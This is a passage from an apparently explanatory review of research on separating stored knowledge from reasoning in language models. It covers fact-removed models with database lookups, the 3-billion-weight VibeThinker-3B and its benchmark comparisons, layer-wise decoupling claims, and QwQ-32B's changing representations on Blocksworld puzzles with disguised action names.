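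But language understanding isn't the kind of reasoning the proposal is about. Zhao and colleagues used those tests as a basic check that removing facts hadn't harmed the model, and they consider complex reasoning an open challenge for the method. Looking up single facts also doesn't suit every question. When they gave a 355-million-weight GPT-2 four relevant Wikipedia articles in the prompt, it completed 75.8% of the statements, compared with 58.7% for the model with lookups, though GPT-2 did worse on biographies.

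The database would at least be easy to inspect, since people can read and correct its entries. It would be a large but simple part of any full explanation, like the dense table in OpenAI's sparse models. It is unknown whether the database makes the network itself simpler, because Zhao and colleagues didn't examine the circuits in their models. They mention mechanistic interpretability only as one of several fields that might combine well with their approach.

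### A strong reasoner with three billion weights

The models with lookups are too small to reason much. *VibeThinker-3B* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) showed what a slightly larger model can do when its developers concentrate on reasoning. The model, developed at the Chinese internet company Sina Weibo, has 3 billion weights, close to the size Karpathy imagined for a cognitive core.

Their results led them to propose the Parametric Compression-Coverage Hypothesis, which divides abilities by how they use a model's weights. Reasoning with checkable answers, as in mathematics and programming, relies on a limited set of general skills such as searching, respecting constraints and correcting errors. A small model could therefore hold these skills in a compact, reusable core. Open-ended knowledge depends on coverage, since each additional fact or unusual case takes up more room in the weights.

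The table compares the model with some others on a mathematics competition (AIME 2026), a set of programming problems (LiveCodeBench), and a set of graduate-level science questions (GPQA-Diamond). Xu and colleagues took the other models' scores from published reports and leaderboards, so the testing conditions may differ.

| Model | Weights | AIME 2026 | LiveCodeBench v6 | GPQA-Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
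| VibeThinker-3B | 3 billion | 94.3 | 80.2 | 70.2 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 4 billion | 84.0 | 62.0 | 76.2 |
| Nemotron-3-Nano | 30 billion | 90.1 | 68.3 | 73.0 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 671 billion | 94.2 | 80.8 | 82.4 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 1 trillion | 93.3 | 85.0 | 87.6 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | not public | 91.7 | 87.4 | 91.9 |

VibeThinker-3B roughly matches DeepSeek V3.2 in mathematics and programming but scores 12 points lower in science. It also succeeded in 123 of 128 attempts at problems from April and May 2026 programming contests, one fewer than Gemini 3 Flash. These contests are less likely to have been in its training data.

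Giving the model more computation removed a much larger share of its errors in mathematics than in science. Xu and colleagues had it write 32 solutions to each problem, check five important claims in each, and favour the answers whose claims held up. This eliminated about half of its remaining errors on AIME 2026, raising the score to 97.1, but only about 9% of those on GPQA-Diamond, raising the score to 72.9. The difference would make sense if many of the science errors came from missing facts, which more reasoning can't supply.

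However, GPQA-Diamond, the only test of knowledge in the comparison, also requires reasoning. Xu and colleagues label it "Knowledge" in their tables but elsewhere describe it as a measure of scientific reasoning. Size also doesn't explain the scores well. Qwen3.5-4B beats VibeThinker-3B by 6 points in science with only a third more weights, and it also beats Nemotron-3-Nano, which has 30 billion weights. VibeThinker-3B's science score may therefore be due as much to its specialised training as to its size. Testing the hypothesis properly would require models of several sizes with the same training, and separate tests of recall and reasoning.

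Nobody tried to keep facts out of the model, so it also isn't a minimal reasoning model in the proposal's sense. Xu and colleagues started with Qwen2.5-Coder-3B, which had already had ordinary pretraining. They trained it on solutions written by stronger models, then used reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and science in turn, with the most emphasis on problems that the model solved about half the time. Its performance shows that excellent reasoning on checkable problems fits into 3 billion weights, but the model may have needed its earlier knowledge, or teachers that knew far more, to learn this.

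A compact reasoning core may still be complex. If training has packed VibeThinker-3B's reasoning tightly into its weights, those weights may be harder to interpret than the weights of a larger model that reasons equally well.

### Looking for a boundary between layers

If ordinary models already keep knowledge and reasoning in different places, researchers could study the reasoning part without training a special model. Yang, Gao and Wu claim in *Decoupling Knowledge and Reasoning in LLMs* (AAAI 2026) that knowledge is mainly in the lower layers and reasoning in the higher ones.

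They gave 15 models multiple-choice questions under two instructions, one to answer immediately and one to reason step by step. They treat accuracy without written steps as a measure of knowledge, and the improvement from writing steps as a measure of reasoning:

reasoning gain = accuracy with steps − accuracy without steps

Averaged over the models, the gain from reasoning was 19.0 percentage points in mathematics, 11.5 in physics and −3.0 in political science. Increasing the size of Qwen models from 1.5 billion to 32 billion weights raised accuracy without reasoning steps by 25.6 points and the gain from reasoning by 5.4. These figures support the paper's abstract, which says that size helps knowledge more than reasoning, although the paper's conclusion says the opposite.

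The smallest Qwen model did worse when it wrote out its reasoning. It corrected 29.9% of its wrong answers, close to the 32-billion-weight model's 33.9%, but it also changed 32.8% of its right answers to wrong ones, compared with 6.8% for the larger model. Yang and colleagues suggest that larger models introduce fewer false claims into their reasoning because they know more. If so, removing facts from a small model could make its reasoning worse, unless it reliably looked up what it didn't know.

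However, a model can also reason without writing anything down, as Claude 3.5 Haiku did in the Dallas example, and the formula would count this as knowledge. The gain from writing steps therefore measures only how much written reasoning helps.

Yang and colleagues tried to locate the two abilities by comparing each layer's activations under the two instructions in a Qwen model with 7 billion weights and a Llama model with 8 billion. The activations were very similar in the lower layers and less similar in the higher ones. The researchers infer that both kinds of answer use the same knowledge retrieval in the lower layers, and that step-by-step answers add reasoning in the higher layers.

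The similarity scores are weak evidence for this. The two instructions call for different first words, and a model's last layers select the next word, so those layers would differ even if the reasoning took place elsewhere. Yang and colleagues didn't change any activations to check what the layers do, but they cite earlier research on editing facts in models, which also places knowledge mainly in the lower layers.

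Other results fit a strict division less well. The edit by Merullo and colleagues damaged factual recall by changing layers 23 to 25 of 32, although those layers might only help to express facts that the model retrieves earlier. To answer the calendar questions that Feucht and colleagues studied, Llama 3.1 8B needs facts both before and after the addition, so cutting the model at a particular layer wouldn't isolate its reasoning.

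### When familiar words take on new meanings

Replacing the names in a problem leaves its logic unchanged but prevents a model from relying on what it knows about the original words. Kharlapenko, Stolfo and colleagues (2026), in *Fluid Representations in Reasoning Models*, used this method to study QwQ-32B, an open model that writes long chains of thought. Their puzzles come from Blocksworld, where the solver rearranges stacks of blocks by picking up, putting down, stacking and unstacking them. In the disguised version, "pick up" might become "attack", and "is on" might become "craves".

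QwQ-32B solved 96% of the ordinary puzzles. With the first set of false names, it solved 35% and wrote more than four times as much. Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, a model of the same size without that reasoning training, fell from 38% to zero. QwQ-32B's accuracy across 15 sets of names ranged from 5% to 47%, and it did worst on sets with a coherent meaning of their own, such as planting and harvesting. Kharlapenko and colleagues conclude that the model is worse at abstracting away from words that already belong together.

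This gives some support to Karpathy's suspicion that knowledge holds models back, but knowledge also helped in other cases. When the false names were random strings, QwQ-32B recognised the puzzle as Blocksworld, matched the strings to the usual actions and needed only about 2,000 tokens. Its high score on the ordinary version also suggests that it benefits from knowing what "pick up" means. A model that reasoned without relying on such associations should do about equally well with familiar and unfamiliar names, so comparing its scores on the two would be a useful test of any minimal reasoning model.

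Kharlapenko and colleagues then looked at how the model represents the actions while it reasons. They averaged the activations over the places where an action's name appeared, then subtracted the average for all the actions to isolate what was specific to that action. At first, the representation of "attack", one of the names for picking up a block, had little in common with those of the other names for it. Over roughly the first 7,000 tokens, the representations of names for the same action became more alike, and those of different actions became less alike. The model was apparently coming to represent each action by its role in the puzzle.

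To test whether this helps, they took representations from late in successful solutions and added them early in new ones. If h is the model's activation at an action's name and v is the late representation, the new activation is

h′ = ⅔ h + ⅓ v

rescaled to the original size. With some sets of names, accuracy rose by up to about 10 percentage points, though the average improvement was smaller. From layer 20 onwards, representations averaged over all the sets of names worked best, and random numbers worked worst. In the first ten layers, however, even random numbers improved accuracy, possibly because they disrupted the words' misleading associations.

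In another experiment, Kharlapenko and colleagues replaced the activations at the actions' names entirely with these averages. The model did better when each action received its own average than when the averages were shuffled among the actions. This suggests that the model can reason with a representation of what an action does, without the word's original meaning. But it still solved a reasonable share of puzzles when every action received the same replacement, so it must get much of its information about the actions from elsewhere.

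QwQ-32B's base model showed similar changes when it read QwQ-32B's solutions. It therefore seems that the ability to give words new roles comes from ordinary pretraining, and that reasoning training mainly leads the model to write enough text to use it. This fits earlier evidence that reasoning training draws on abilities a model already has. It doesn't show whether a model could develop this ability without learning the usual meanings of words from a large body of text.

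The experiments cover one model and one kind of puzzle, and they don't identify the attention heads or neurons that change the representations. They give researchers something to look for in a model's reasoning but don't yet explain how the weights produce it.

### Comparing a model with its knowledge-poor twin

None of the studies here applies interpretability methods to both a model with little stored knowledge and a comparable ordinary model. That comparison would test the proposal directly, and some of the models it needs already exist.

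The model pairs that Zhao and colleagues trained are the best match, since both models in a pair have the same design, size and source text. Researchers could choose tasks that both models do equally well, such as tracking names or matching pronouns, and compare the circuits each model uses. But these models still contain some facts, and the model that uses lookups also has to learn when and how to query a database, which may need separate circuits.

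Researchers could compare OLMo-2 7B before and after its edit on harder tasks, including logic. But a negative result would be hard to interpret, because the model's reasoning circuits formed while it was also learning facts. Deleting the facts afterwards wouldn't necessarily rearrange neurons that had come to serve several purposes. VibeThinker-3B reasons much better than either, but it has no counterpart that learned fewer facts.
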